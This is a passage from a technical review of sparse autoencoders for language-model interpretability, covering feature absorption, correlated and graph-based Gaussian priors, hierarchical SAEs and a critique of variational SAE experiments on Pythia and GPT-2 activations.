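Negative correlations are also a problem. A Gaussian prior with a correlation of −0.8 between two latents favors codes in which one is positive and the other negative, but a ReLU encoder never outputs negative values. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) instead let a single latent take both signs, so it can represent opposites such as "pressure too high" and "pressure too low". This greatly reduced the share of dead latents, even with half as many latents as the SAE they compared it with. But in a blinded check, they rarely found a latent whose two signs had clearly opposite meanings.

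### Feature absorption

Adding latents reduces hedging but worsens another problem, absorption. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE latent that appeared to detect words starting with S. It fired on most such words but not on "short". A separate latent for "short" fired instead, and its dictionary column included some of the "starts with S" direction. Removing that part of the column removed most of the latent's effect on the model's spelling of the word, so the model had relied on that part.

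They call this feature absorption. It happens when one feature, the child, occurs only when another, the parent, does. A correct code for "short" needs two active latents, one for the parent and one for the child. If the child's column includes the parent's direction, one latent gives an equally good reconstruction, so the sparsity penalty favors the wrong dictionary. In a toy model with four features, the SAE learned all of them when they were independent, but absorption appeared when one became the child of another. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

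Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word for a related failure, in which several children collapse into a single shared direction. Suppose the loss charges λ per active latent, k children are active, and ignoring what distinguishes them leaves an error of α² for each. Separate latents cost kλ, while one shared latent costs λ + kα². The shared latent is therefore cheaper when

λ > α²k / (k − 1)

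With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and 0.28 for ten. In synthetic tests, the change occurred within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings.

Researchers have mostly tried to prevent absorption through the architecture or the reconstruction loss. A Matryoshka SAE, for example, requires nested subsets of its latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, which discourages gaps in the general latents. But Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso point out that hedging then occurs in the small subsets. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) add conditions on both activation and reconstruction that link each child latent to its parent, and report that their model learns many more hierarchical pairs than existing SAEs.

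A correlated prior could also discourage absorption, at least on paper. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions and both have strength 1. The correct code has two latents at 1, and the absorbed code has one latent at 1.41. If the encoder's noise is fixed, the penalties on the means are:

| Penalty | Correct code | Absorbed code |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| Isotropic Gaussian prior | 1.00 | 1.00 |
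| Gaussian prior with correlation 0.8 | 0.56 | 2.78 |

The L1 penalty favors absorption, the isotropic prior favors neither absorption nor the correct code, and the correlated prior strongly favors the correct code. But a Gaussian prior does not produce sparse codes, and adding L1 or TopK to make them sparse rewards absorption again. The correlated prior also raises the activation of the "short" latent on every other word that starts with S, just as it raises that of the Paris latent in French text.

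## What do block and graph priors assume about related features?

Block and graph priors replace the roughly 2.1 million free entries of a full covariance with a simple pattern that a researcher can choose before training. Shortly after proposing the V-SAE in June 2025, its inventors suggested three such patterns: blocks of related latents, a graph or tree that links latents, and a curved space in which trees fit well.

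### Blocks

A block-diagonal covariance divides the latents into groups, allowing correlations within each group but keeping different groups independent. If 2,048 latents form 128 blocks of 16, the covariance has 17,408 free entries. If every pair within a block has the same correlation ρ, the researcher only has to choose the groups and ρ.

The assumption is that features come in families, and that the strength of one feature is informative about its relatives but not about other families. With equal positive correlations and variance 1, each latent in a block is

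zᵢ = √ρ s + √(1 − ρ) eᵢ

where s is a standard normal value that the whole block shares, and eᵢ is a separate one for each latent. In a block of latents about France, s might be how much the text concerns France. With ρ = 0.8, this shared quantity accounts for 80% of the variance of every latent in the block, yet it has no latent of its own. A Gaussian block is also never switched off as a whole, unlike the blocks of a group-sparse prior.

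Equal correlations leave part of the rotation problem unsolved. For three latents with pairwise correlations of 0.8, the prior has a variance of 2.6 along the line where all three are equal and 0.2 in every direction perpendicular to it. If their dictionary columns are perpendicular and have length 1, rotating the code around that line changes neither the prior nor the best achievable ELBO. The prior can therefore identify what the three features share, but not the individual features. If several blocks have the same size and the same ρ, a rotation can also mix their shared quantities. Separating them would require a sparsity rule or unequal correlations.

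### Graphs

A graph prior links individual pairs of latents. Each edge has a positive weight w, which is larger for latents that the researcher considers more closely related. The graph's Laplacian L is a matrix with the total weight of each latent's edges on the diagonal and −w in the entry for each linked pair. The prior uses it as a precision matrix, with a small constant ε added to the diagonal:

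Λ = L + εI

To see what this penalizes, give every latent the same noise variance σ². The general KL formula then becomes

KL = ½ [σ² trace(Λ) + μᵀΛμ − log det Λ − k log σ² − k]

As σ goes to zero, the first term vanishes. The term −k log σ² grows without limit, but it doesn't depend on the means, so it exerts no force on them. The only remaining term that depends on the code z = μ is

½zᵀΛz = ½ Σ w(zᵢ − zⱼ)² + ½ε‖z‖²

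where the sum runs over the edges. It follows from the definition of L, because an edge adds w to two diagonal entries and −w to two others, and so contributes w(zᵢ² + zⱼ² − 2zᵢzⱼ). The graph prior therefore assumes that linked latents have similar values on each token.

As an example, link "French text" to "mentions Paris", and "mentions Paris" to "mentions the Louvre", with weights of 1. The Laplacian has the rows (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1), and the penalties are:

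| Code (French, Paris, Louvre) | zᵀLz | KL penalty on the mean, with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.15 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.55 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1.05 |
| (5, 5, 5) | 0 | 3.75 |

The column for zᵀLz shows why the prior needs ε. Without it, the codes (5, 5, 5) and (5000, 5000, 5000) would be as probable as (0, 0, 0). L has no inverse, so the prior would have to spread evenly over an infinite line, which no probability distribution can do, and the KL term would be infinite. Every separate part of the graph has this problem, including any latent without edges. Adding ε gives the prior a finite variance of 1/ε along the line where all the latents in a connected part are equal.

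The value of ε also sets the correlations. With ε = 0.1, the correlation is 0.87 between French and Paris and 0.76 between French and the Louvre, although no edge joins those two. With ε = 1, the correlations fall to 0.45 and 0.20. Two latents with no edge between them can therefore be correlated, but once all the other latents are known, neither gives further information about the other. A graph prior with positive weights never makes a correlation negative, so it can't represent features that exclude each other.

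### Smoothness against sparsity

In a sparse code, one latent fires while most of its neighbors stay at zero, so related latents have very different values. The graph penalty grows with these differences. If a latent with 256 edges of weight 1 fires alone at strength 1, zᵀLz is 256. The penalty would be zero if the neighbors all fired at the same strength as the latent and had no edges outside this group.

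Like the correlated prior in the earlier French and Paris example, the graph prior pushes up inactive latents related to an active one. If only the French latent is active, at strength 1, raising the Paris and Louvre latents to 0.84 and 0.76 cuts the KL penalty from 0.55 to its minimum of 0.13, but raises the L1 penalty from 1 to 2.6.

A researcher can combine the graph and L1 penalties, but the L1 penalty has to be strong enough to keep inactive latents at exactly zero. If we ignore reconstruction error, the graph penalty pushes an inactive latent up with a force equal to the sum of wzⱼ over its active neighbors, and the L1 penalty pushes it down with a constant force λ. The latent stays at zero only if λ is at least as large as that sum. A latent with many active neighbors therefore needs a larger λ, which further shrinks the latents that should be active.

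The graph penalty can also be low for the wrong reasons. As with the L1 penalty, rescaling alone can reduce it, so the column lengths need a limit. Two linked latents that are both dead incur no penalty because they have the same value on every token, so an autoencoder can lower the penalty by letting whole groups of linked latents die.

### Trees and curved spaces

The tree prior arranges latents in a graph, with general latents branching into more specific ones. It uses the graph's Laplacian, so it assumes that a child's value resembles its parent's and that siblings are related only through their parents.

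This looks like a natural way to describe hierarchies, and a correlated prior did discourage absorption in the earlier example with a parent and a single child. But it works badly for a parent with many children. Suppose "dog" is linked to ten breeds with weights of 1:

| Active latents | zᵀLz |
|---|---|
| Dog and all ten breeds at 1 | 0 |
| Corgi alone at 1.41 (absorbed) | 2 |
| Dog and corgi at 1 | 9 |
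| Dog alone at 1 | 10 |

The correct code for a corgi has a penalty of 9, because nine of the ten breed latents differ from their parent, "dog". The absorbed code, in which the corgi latent also covers the "dog" direction, has a penalty of only 2. The tree prior favors absorption when a parent has more than three children of equal weight. This happens because Gaussian correlations are symmetric, while the relation between breeds and dogs is not, since every corgi is a dog but hardly any dog belongs to all ten breeds.

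A hyperbolic prior instead represents a tree through distance. In hyperbolic space, the available room grows roughly exponentially with distance from the center. A circle of radius 5 has a circumference of 466 in the hyperbolic plane, compared with 31 in a flat plane. The number of branches in a tree grows similarly with depth, so general concepts can sit near the center and specific ones near the edge without crowding.

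The hyperbolic prior is harder to combine with an SAE because it gives each *code* a position in a tree, whereas an SAE needs relations between *latents*. An activation in superposition also contains many features from different branches, and a single position can't represent them all. The paper that introduced the V-SAE proposed this prior but did not test it.

### Do features form blocks?

The evidence for blocks came from a small synthetic test, which embedded five family relations (parent, sibling, spouse, uncle and grandparent) as vectors and sorted them into nuclear family and in-laws. The average cosine similarity was about 0.72 within the two blocks and 0.18 across them. The nuclear-family block also appeared to split into smaller clusters. A linear combination of the "parent" and "sibling" vectors predicted "uncle" with an error of about 1, compared with 7 or more for a random target.

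This does not show that language models have the same structure, because the data were artificial and five relations give only ten pairs. To reveal the smaller clusters, the researchers used linear discriminant analysis, which starts from group labels and finds the directions that best separate the groups. The clearer groups are therefore partly a product of the method.

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, studied a real language model on a larger scale. They took an SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and ran 50,000 documents through the model. They counted two latents as occurring together if both fired within the same block of 256 tokens. Their most successful measure of association was the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two on/off variables.

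They then clustered the latents twice, once by joint occurrence and once by the cosine similarity of their dictionary columns. The agreement between the two clusterings was 954 standard deviations above chance. A simple classifier could also predict a latent's joint-occurrence cluster from its column, beating random columns by 74 standard deviations. One cluster was most active on computer code and mathematics. When they used three clusters, the other two corresponded mainly to scientific papers and to short messages and dialogue.

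These large numbers rule out randomly placed columns, but they don't measure how strong the link is, because with thousands of latents even a modest link can be many standard deviations from chance. Some of the link may come from the SAE rather than the language model, since the hedging experiments showed that SAEs can mix correlated features into one another's columns.

Li and colleagues searched the dictionary for finer structure in the form of parallelograms. For example, "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" would form one if the step from "man" to "woman" were the same as the step from "king" to "queen". They found mostly noise. In the model's activations, unrelated properties such as word length distorted the shapes, and removing the directions for those properties made the parallelograms much clearer. A prior built from raw similarities could therefore encode word length along with meaning.

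### Similar directions and joint activity

A researcher who builds a graph prior from cosine similarities assumes that latents with similar directions are active together. There is some support for this in Li and colleagues' SAEs, where latents with more similar columns tended to have higher phi coefficients, though the effect was weaker in the model's first layer than in layer 12.

Correlated features may point in similar directions because interference between them can be useful. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained models to store lists of the words in internet texts in superposition. When words tended to occur together, the models arranged their directions to overlap so that the presence of one word strengthened the signal for the others. ReLUs still filtered out false detections.

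Features with similar directions may not fire together. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examines a model with directions for 4,516 intersections on a map. The directions for intersections with the same legal moves had an average cosine similarity of 0.23. Similarity was somewhat higher for intersections close together on the map (0.29) than for those far apart (0.21), but distance clearly didn't explain all of it. Each direction probably represents the current position, in which case no two of these features can be present at once. Their directions would be similar because they have the same consequences for the next move, and a prior under which they tend to fire together would be wrong.

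Hierarchies lead to the same problem. If the model represents each breed as the sum of a "dog" direction and a breed-specific direction, all perpendicular and of equal length, then "corgi" and "greyhound" have a cosine similarity of 0.5, although few tokens refer to both.

The correlation between two features also depends on the span of text over which it is measured. Suppose "Monday" and "Tuesday" each occur on 1% of tokens, never on the same one, but always in the same 256-token blocks. Their phi coefficient is then 1 across blocks and −0.01 across tokens. A V-SAE's prior treats each token separately, so only the token-level coefficient is relevant to it. Li and colleagues' clusters may largely reflect topics that persist through a document rather than features that fire on the same token.

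The two words never occur on the same token, yet their correlation is almost zero (−0.01) because each is absent from nearly all tokens. A covariance matrix can therefore hardly distinguish sparse features that never occur together from independent ones.

### The GPT-2 crosscoder test

In July 2025 the same research group tested a graph penalty on a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that uses one code to connect activations from several layers. In the equations of *From Oragnized Shelves to Layered Catalogs*, the crosscoder takes the activation at one layer as input and predicts the activation at the next. The activations came from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as it processed TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

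The researchers compared three losses. Each combined reconstruction error with a different term: an L1 penalty in the first, a KL term with the isotropic prior in the second, and a graph penalty without L1 in the third. To build the graph, they used another language model to turn sentences into vectors and linked each sentence to its 256 nearest neighbors.

| | L1 | Isotropic prior | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
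| Variance explained (R²) | 0.940 | 0.687 | 0.935 |
| Dead latents | 92.8% | 13.2% | 84.7% |
| Average activation frequency | 7.2% | 86.8% | 15.3% |
| Average activation strength | 1.39 | 0.05 | 0.73 |

The results do not support their conclusion that a structured penalty can replace L1 for getting sparse codes that reconstruct well, or their conclusion that the isotropic prior failed because it ignores the relations in the data.

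A code is sparse if few latents are active on each token, but the sparsity claim relies on the share of dead latents, which measures unused capacity. The activation frequencies seem to cover only live latents, because the median frequency in the L1 model was above zero even though most of its latents were dead. If so, multiplying the share of live latents by their average frequency gives the share of the dictionary that is active on an average token: 0.5% with L1, 2.3% with the graph prior and 75% with the isotropic prior. By this estimate, the graph model used about four and a half times as many active latents as the L1 model and still reconstructed slightly less well. Its many dead latents may be a side effect of the penalty, which doesn't penalize groups of latents that die together.

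The graph and isotropic models differ in more than their priors, because the graph model was deterministic, with no encoder noise and no KL term. The researchers argue that this difference doesn't matter, but they didn't run a crosscoder with a KL term and a graph-based precision matrix, which could show whether they are right. They expected that model to match or beat the graph penalty, and *From Oragnized Shelves to Layered Catalogs* lists it as a next step. If the isotropic model sampled its codes, the noise alone could explain its poor reconstruction, as it largely did in Baker and Li's V-SAE.

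It's also unclear what the graph represented, because the penalty compares pairs of latents while the edges connect pairs of sentences. Before training, latent 17 has no relation to sentence 17, so using the sentence graph for latents would link the latents more or less at random. If the penalty instead compared the codes of similar sentences, it would be a reasonable way to give similar inputs similar codes, but it would not be the Laplacian prior derived above. A run with shuffled edges would have shown whether the choice of edges made any difference.

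The test of whether the codes reflected the sentence graph gave almost no difference:

| | L1 | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, top 64 | 1.29% | 1.34% |
| Precision, top 128 | 2.35% | 2.36% |
| Precision, top 256 | 5.47% | 5.28% |
| Ranking score (NDCG), top 64 | 0.213 | 0.209 |

Precision is the share of retrieved neighbors that are also neighbors in the graph. For lists of 64, it amounts to fewer than one correct neighbor per list for either model. The graph model's precision was slightly higher than L1's at 64 and slightly lower at 256, and L1 had the better ranking score at every length. The researchers attribute that to one-way links in their graph and still conclude that the penalty aligned the code with the graph. But the table doesn't establish that either code reflected the graph, because they report no chance level and precision rose with the length of the list, even though the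 closest matches should be the most reliable.

This leaves little direct evidence about graph priors in V-SAEs. The crosscoder post's series lists an earlier part on them, but that part seems never to have appeared, because the crosscoder post is numbered fourth while its text describes it as the third. A planned model with several codes, from fine to coarse, also had no results yet.

### Smoothing the dictionary instead of the code

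A graph over latents is hard to build before training because nobody knows yet what the latents will represent. In *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (ICML 2026), Yeon, Cinus and colleagues avoid this problem by building the graph over the language model's neurons, which already exist. They link neurons that are active together and smooth each dictionary column over this graph.

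For a column w, a Laplacian penalty of this kind is

wᵀLw = Σ a(wₘ − wₙ)²

where wₘ and wₙ are the column's entries for two linked neurons and a is the weight of their edge. The formula has the same form as the graph prior on codes, but its meaning is different. It assumes that a feature direction involves linked neurons to a similar degree, and it contains no term for which latents fire together. It therefore doesn't push related latents to become active, and so doesn't directly conflict with sparsity.

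Yeon and colleagues used the resulting directions for steering, which means changing a model's behavior by altering its activations as it runs. They wanted models to refuse harmful requests but still answer harmless ones. On Llama 3 8B, adding the graph to an otherwise identical method improved the score by 20.1 points on JailbreakBench and 16.8 on HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests. This comparison is much better controlled than the crosscoder test, but it measures how useful the directions are for steering. A smoother direction could steer better because it combines several features that all contribute to refusal, which would be a fault in a dictionary meant to separate features.

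### Building the hierarchy into the autoencoder

Hierarchical SAEs express relations between latents as rules about which of them may be active. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) starts with an ordinary TopK SAE for general concepts and gives each of its latents a small SAE for more specific concepts. The small SAE runs only if that latent is active, and keeps only one of its own latents active.

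Unlike a tree-shaped Gaussian, these rules prevent a corgi latent from firing without its parent and "dog" from activating ten breeds at once. The parent latent also represents what the family has in common, which a block prior leaves out of the code. The design follows earlier evidence that language models represent a specific concept as the sum of a general direction and a more specific one.

The researchers trained the model on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B. One general latent responded to marriage, and it had child latents for "divorce" and "engagement". The hierarchical model reconstructed activations better than an ordinary TopK SAE. Absorption was also less common and increased more slowly as the dictionary grew. The hierarchical model used more similar latents for translations of the same sentence. The top latents for English and French differed by an average of 8.4 out of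 a possible 16, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary SAE.

Part of the improvement in reconstruction probably comes from extra capacity. Each active parent can add a child, so the hierarchical model can use twice as many latents for the same K. The results on absorption and translation are better evidence for the hierarchy, since more latents usually make absorption worse.

Other designs have to learn which latents belong together, and joint activity is a poor guide. Cao and colleagues give two examples. One latent had no recognizable meaning, but it fired on 20% of tokens, so it looked like the parent of many unrelated latents. Another responded to times, such as "today" and "morning", and appeared to be the parent of a latent that responded to "Republican" and "Democrat", because it was active, though only weakly, whenever the political latent was. A graph that linked latents just because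 they fire together would include both errors.

Their Tree SAE therefore also requires the columns of both parent and child to point towards the child concept's true direction, which the researchers estimate with a separately trained classifier when they check a pair. During training, each level of the tree must reconstruct the activation together with the levels above it, which encourages parents and children to align. The method also periodically moves dead children to other parents, so it can correct mistakes in the initial tree, which a fixed tree prior can't do.

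Even with these rules, a good hierarchy is difficult to learn. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) set out seven requirements and tested existing SAEs on visual data. The latents usually offered a basis for sensible hierarchies, but absorption consistently damaged the relations between latents. In the familiar form of absorption, the parent switches off. The paper also describes a soft form, in which the parent gradually weakens as its child becomes stronger.

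Soft absorption is one problem that a Gaussian correlation might suit. Grandien and colleagues require a parent's strength to rise with that of its most active child, but only on inputs where at least one child is active. A correlation can express this relation between strengths, but it would have to apply only to latents that are already on. The correlations in an ordinary Gaussian prior over the whole code can't be limited in this way.

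## What happens when a Gaussian prior is put on a language model's activations?

Baker and Li have published two versions of the main test of the isotropic prior on a language model, and they explain its failure differently in each. In 2025, they reported that most latents in their V-SAE had died, and they blamed the KL term. Their November 2026 rewrite, which includes new experiments, shows that the original code never sampled from the posterior, and that sampling, once turned on, does far more damage than the KL term.

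### The 2025 comparison

Baker and Li hypothesized that sampling would create a "dispersive pressure". An ordinary SAE gives each latent a single value. If the encoder outputs a distribution instead, each latent covers a blurred area around its direction, and they expected the latents to move apart so that these areas would not overlap. In a forum version of the study, Baker, Li and colleagues (2025) say they chose a Gaussian because it was simple and familiar, and that the dispersal mattered more than the specific prior. They were not asking whether a language model's features are independent.

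The arithmetic of a linear decoder gives little support to the hypothesis that noise pushes latents' directions apart. Independent noise adds an error that depends on the lengths of the dictionary columns but not on the angles between them, so adding noise to two latents with nearly the same direction increases the error as much as adding it to two perpendicular ones. Noise could push directions apart only indirectly, for example through learned noise levels or by changing which latents TopK selects.

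The first experiments relied on the prior alone to make the code sparse. According to the project's run log, *Comparison of Variational Methods in SAEs* (June 2025), all 8,192 latents stayed active with a Gaussian prior, and Laplace and spike-and-slab priors did no better. We should expect this for the Gaussian, because its squared penalty pulls a latent towards zero more weakly as the latent gets closer, so it doesn't produce exact zeros. The encoder also had no ReLU to set negative values to zero. But an ordinary SAE was also difficult to bring to a chosen sparsity, according to the log, so the implementation or its settings may have contributed. The researchers then added TopK, which limits the number of active latents under any prior.

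For the main comparison, Baker and Li trained a TopK V-SAE and a TopK SAE on the first layer of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Training took 20,000 steps on TinyStories, with K set to 64, 128, 256 or 512.

The V-SAE did slightly worse on most measures of reconstruction. When its reconstructions replaced the original activations, the language model predicted text less well at every K. The V-SAE also explained slightly less variance, except at K = 256, where the two autoencoders were equal. But its reconstructions had a slightly higher cosine similarity to the original activations.

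The number of live latents differed much more. By one count, the V-SAE had 1,227, 82% fewer than the SAE's 6,970. The V-SAE scored better on two tests of whether removing latents affects only the intended concept, but Baker and Li thought this was probably because it had fewer live latents. They concluded that variational methods are "not a promising direction for sparse autoencoder development".

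Baker and Li also mapped the latents with t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional data in two dimensions and tries to keep similar items close together. The V-SAE's latents looked more evenly spread, which they took as support for dispersive pressure. This is weak evidence, because t-SNE distorts distances and the ten clusters on each map were arbitrary. A direct measurement in the forum version suggested that the V-SAE's features were less spread out than the SAE's. At K = 64, the average cosine similarity between live dictionary columns was 0.0058 in the V-SAE and 0.0001 in the SAE. But both values are tiny, and an average over all pairs could hide a few near-duplicates.

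### A V-SAE that never samples

Baker and Li fixed the noise variance of every latent at 1. In the KL term for the isotropic prior, σ² − log σ² − 1 is then zero and only ½μ² remains for each latent, so

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + (β/2)‖μ‖²

The second term is an L2 penalty, which penalizes the squared length of the code. In an ordinary VAE, the noise would still distinguish this model from a deterministic autoencoder. In *From Variational to Deterministic Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Sajjadi and colleagues (2019) studied VAEs with fixed variance, which add the same amount of noise to every code. They pointed out that removing this noise leaves a deterministic autoencoder, and kept a penalty of ½‖z‖² on its code.

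Baker and Li's program had the same problem, apparently unnoticed. The equations in the 2025 version add noise to the means, but the code skips the sampling step when the variance is fixed, so the first "variational" model was a TopK SAE with an L2 penalty. Its results are not evidence about sampling, which can't have caused any dispersal on the t-SNE maps.

The run log contains another hint that the earlier model added no noise. With about 64 active latents, the ordinary TopK SAE explained 71% of the variance and the variational one 72%. The variational model also did better than the ordinary one at β = 0.01, whereas in the 2026 experiments, a V-SAE that did sample explained no variance at that β. The two experiments used different activations and dictionary sizes, but such a large contrast would be surprising if both models had added noise.

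For the rewrite, Baker and Li used GELU-1L, a one-layer language model, and SAEs with 2,048 latents and K = 256. They trained each SAE with 13 random seeds, which makes it easier to tell a small effect from chance. Without sampling, the V-SAE at β = 1 came within about one percentage point of the ordinary TopK SAE's explained variance, so the KL term alone did little harm to reconstruction.

They attribute the remaining difference between the original V-SAE and an ordinary TopK SAE to five implementation details rather than to variational inference. The 2025 descriptions already show some differences of this kind. The V-SAE's encoder had no ReLU, its training raised β gradually, and the run log shows 65 active latents for the V-SAE and 64 for the SAE. These are unrelated to the prior, but small differences can matter when two models perform almost equally well.

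### What an L2 penalty rewards

The L2 penalty shrinks latents, though not in the same way as L1. Suppose an activation contains one feature of strength a, and one latent has the right dictionary column, with length 1. Training minimises

(a − z)² + (β/2)z²

and the minimum lies at z = a/(1 + β/2). With β = 1, the latent is two thirds of the correct strength. L1 subtracts a fixed amount from every latent, whereas L2 removes a fixed proportion, so it doesn't set weak features to zero.

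Proportional shrinkage may also explain an odd result from 2025, in which the V-SAE had a higher cosine similarity but explained less variance. If every latent shrinks by the same proportion, the reconstruction becomes too short but keeps its direction, which lowers explained variance without changing cosine similarity.

The other effect concerns how a code divides its activity. Suppose a feature needs a total strength of c. One latent at c has a squared length of c². Two latents with identical dictionary columns can each take a value of c/2 and produce the same reconstruction, but their squared length is only

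(c/2)² + (c/2)² = c²/2

The L2 penalty therefore halves when the autoencoder uses two latents for one feature. L1 is indifferent, because c/2 + c/2 = c. Splitting also reduces shrinkage, as the best codes for a feature of strength 1 show at β = 1:

| Identical latents sharing the feature | Value of each | Total strength | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
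| 4 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

A spare latent can lower the loss by copying another latent's direction. This is undesirable because the autoencoder should give each feature its own latent, and it also works against the dispersal that Baker and Li expected.

TopK limits the splitting because each copy uses one of the K places, leaving fewer for other features. The limit is fairly loose in the 2026 setup, where 256 latents can be active for an activation with only 512 dimensions. At K = 20, each duplicate would take up a much larger share of the available places.

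A penalty applied before TopK doesn't have to reward splitting. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) tested two alternatives on image models. One divides the L1 norm of the code by its L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). This ratio is 1 for a single nonzero latent and 1.41 for two equal ones, so the penalty discourages duplicates. The other applies L1 only to the values that TopK does not select, which encourages a latent to stay near zero unless it is among the strongest.

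Both penalties usually made latents more specific, measured by how similar the images that activate them are, without worsening reconstruction. For one image model trained on ImageNet, with K = 32, the average score rose from 0.346 to 0.414 with the ratio and to 0.474 with the L1 penalty on unselected values. The gains were much smaller for some other models. These results suggest that TopK can work well with a penalty on the code, and that the form of the penalty matters.

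### Why so many latents died

The 2025 version attributed the dead latents to the KL term. TopK passes only the selected latents to the decoder, but the KL penalty applies to all of them. If a latent isn't selected, the reconstruction error doesn't push it to grow, while the KL term keeps pulling it towards zero. Baker and Li argued that many latents eventually stopped activating.

The prior's pull toward zero could cause latents to die, but only if it shrinks some latents more than others. TopK keeps the latents with the largest activations, so if all of them shrank by the same proportion, it would select the same ones as before. Uneven shrinkage is possible because minimizing the reconstruction error keeps the selected latents from shrinking as much as the rest.

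Jacquier and colleagues applied their penalties only to latents that TopK had selected at least once in the current batch, because penalizing the others would increase the number of dead latents. With this precaution, the L1 penalty on unselected values often reduced the number of dead latents, in one test from 69 to 9 out of 8,192.

The rewrite reveals another possible cause, which is that the Pythia V-SAE was trained without AuxK, an extra loss designed to revive dead latents. As *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) describes, AuxK takes the strongest dead latents, usually 512 of them, and trains them to reconstruct the error that remains after the active latents have reconstructed an activation. This gives dead latents a training signal that TopK would otherwise block.

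The rewrite also corrects the size of the Pythia dictionaries to 8,192 latents. The 2025 version gives 2,048, which can't be right because the SAE had 6,970 live latents. At the corrected size, 85% of the V-SAE's latents were dead, compared with 15% of the SAE's. Gao and colleagues had found that up to 90% of latents can die in a TopK SAE without countermeasures, so the V-SAE could have had this many dead latents even without the KL term.

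This doesn't prove that the missing AuxK loss was responsible. A V-SAE with both AuxK and the KL term, and another with neither, would separate the two explanations. The original comparison can't, so its main result provides little evidence that a Gaussian prior kills latents.

### Turning the noise on

With sampling on, the V-SAE's explained variance fell from 90.0% to 32.9%. The KL term can't be the main cause, because removing it recovered only 3.9% of the drop.

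Most of the damage comes from adding the noise before TopK, where it can change which latents are active as well as how strongly. If the noise pushes a relevant latent out of the top K, the decoder receives nothing from it.

Baker and Li found that the noise was 80 to 540 times larger than the gap at the TopK cutoff, which is the difference between the weakest selected latent and the strongest rejected one. If both latents have the same amount of noise, they swap places in more than 49% of draws even at the lower ratio.

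The overlap between selections was close to chance, which is more important than this ratio. Two random selections of 256 latents from 2,048 share 32 on average, or 12.5%. The noise was therefore changing much of the selection, including latents well away from the cutoff. The ratio alone would not show that the selection is bad, because neighboring values among 2,048 latents are bound to be close, and swapping the 256th with the 257th may hardly affect the reconstruction.

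A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose most latents have a mean of zero and the same noise level σ. TopK keeps one latent in eight, so the cutoff lies at about 1.15σ. The chance of selection then depends on the mean as follows:

| Mean of the latent | Chance of selection |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% |
| 0.5σ | 26% |
| 1σ | 44% |
| 2σ | 80% |
| 3σ | 97% |

A latent needs a mean of about 3σ before TopK selects it reliably. When 256 latents together reconstruct one activation, many of them probably have means below that. Each time TopK misses one, it instead selects a latent that may be unrelated to the activation.

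Without the KL term, the encoder could in principle make selection less random by reducing σ or increasing the means. But σ has a minimum of about 0.05 in this model, and if the dictionary columns have length 1, the decoder can't shrink larger means back to the right size. This may be why removing the KL term helped so little. Random selection could also harm the dictionary during training, because the reconstruction error then adjusts columns that are irrelevant to the current token.

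#### Other selection rules

The rewrite also varied the noise with BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which respond to it differently from TopK. BatchTopK limits the total number of active latents across a batch, so wrongly selecting a latent for one token can prevent a useful latent from being selected for another.

JumpReLU doesn't fix the number of active latents, so false activations don't displace correct ones, but there may be many of them. Suppose 2,048 latents all have a mean of zero. A threshold of σ would activate about 325 of them by chance, 2σ about 47, and 3σ about 3. Higher thresholds let less noise into the code, but they also remove real features weaker than the threshold.

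For all three rules, adding the noise *after* selection would make the reconstruction less precise but wouldn't change which latents are selected, so it wouldn't replace relevant latents with irrelevant ones. With columns of length 1, independent noise would add σ² to the expected squared error for each selected latent, or 0.64 per activation at σ = 0.05 and K = 256.

### A Gaussian prior that works with sampling

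*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* provides a counterexample to the 2025 conclusion about variational methods. Its model, VAEase, uses the same N(0, I) prior and samples its codes, but in place of a TopK step it multiplies each sampled latent by 1 − σ before passing it to the decoder. The decoder therefore receives zero when σ = 1 and 90% of the sampled value when σ = 0.1.

VAEase adds a gate so that the Gaussian prior no longer penalizes a latent for being reliably off. A latent is off when its posterior equals the prior, with a mean of 0 and σ = 1. The KL penalty is then zero, and the gate stops the latent's noise from reaching the decoder.

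An active latent needs low noise, which the KL term penalizes. With a mean of 1 and σ = 0.1, the penalty is 2.3 nats, nearly all from the term −log σ, which doesn't depend on the latent's strength. When σ is very small, the KL term therefore adds a roughly similar amount for each active latent, so it is much closer to counting active latents than the L2 penalty is.

The researchers tested VAEase on about 2.1 million activations from a Pythia model:

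| Model | Reconstruction error | Average active latents |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 | 46.2 | 38.2 |
| TopK SAE | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| Ordinary VAE | 48.0 | 87.9 |
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 |

VAEase had the lowest error and used the fewest latents. The ordinary VAE had the same prior but did worst on both measures, so the prior can't explain the improvement. The improvement came from letting the decoder filter out noise from whichever latents are inactive for each token.

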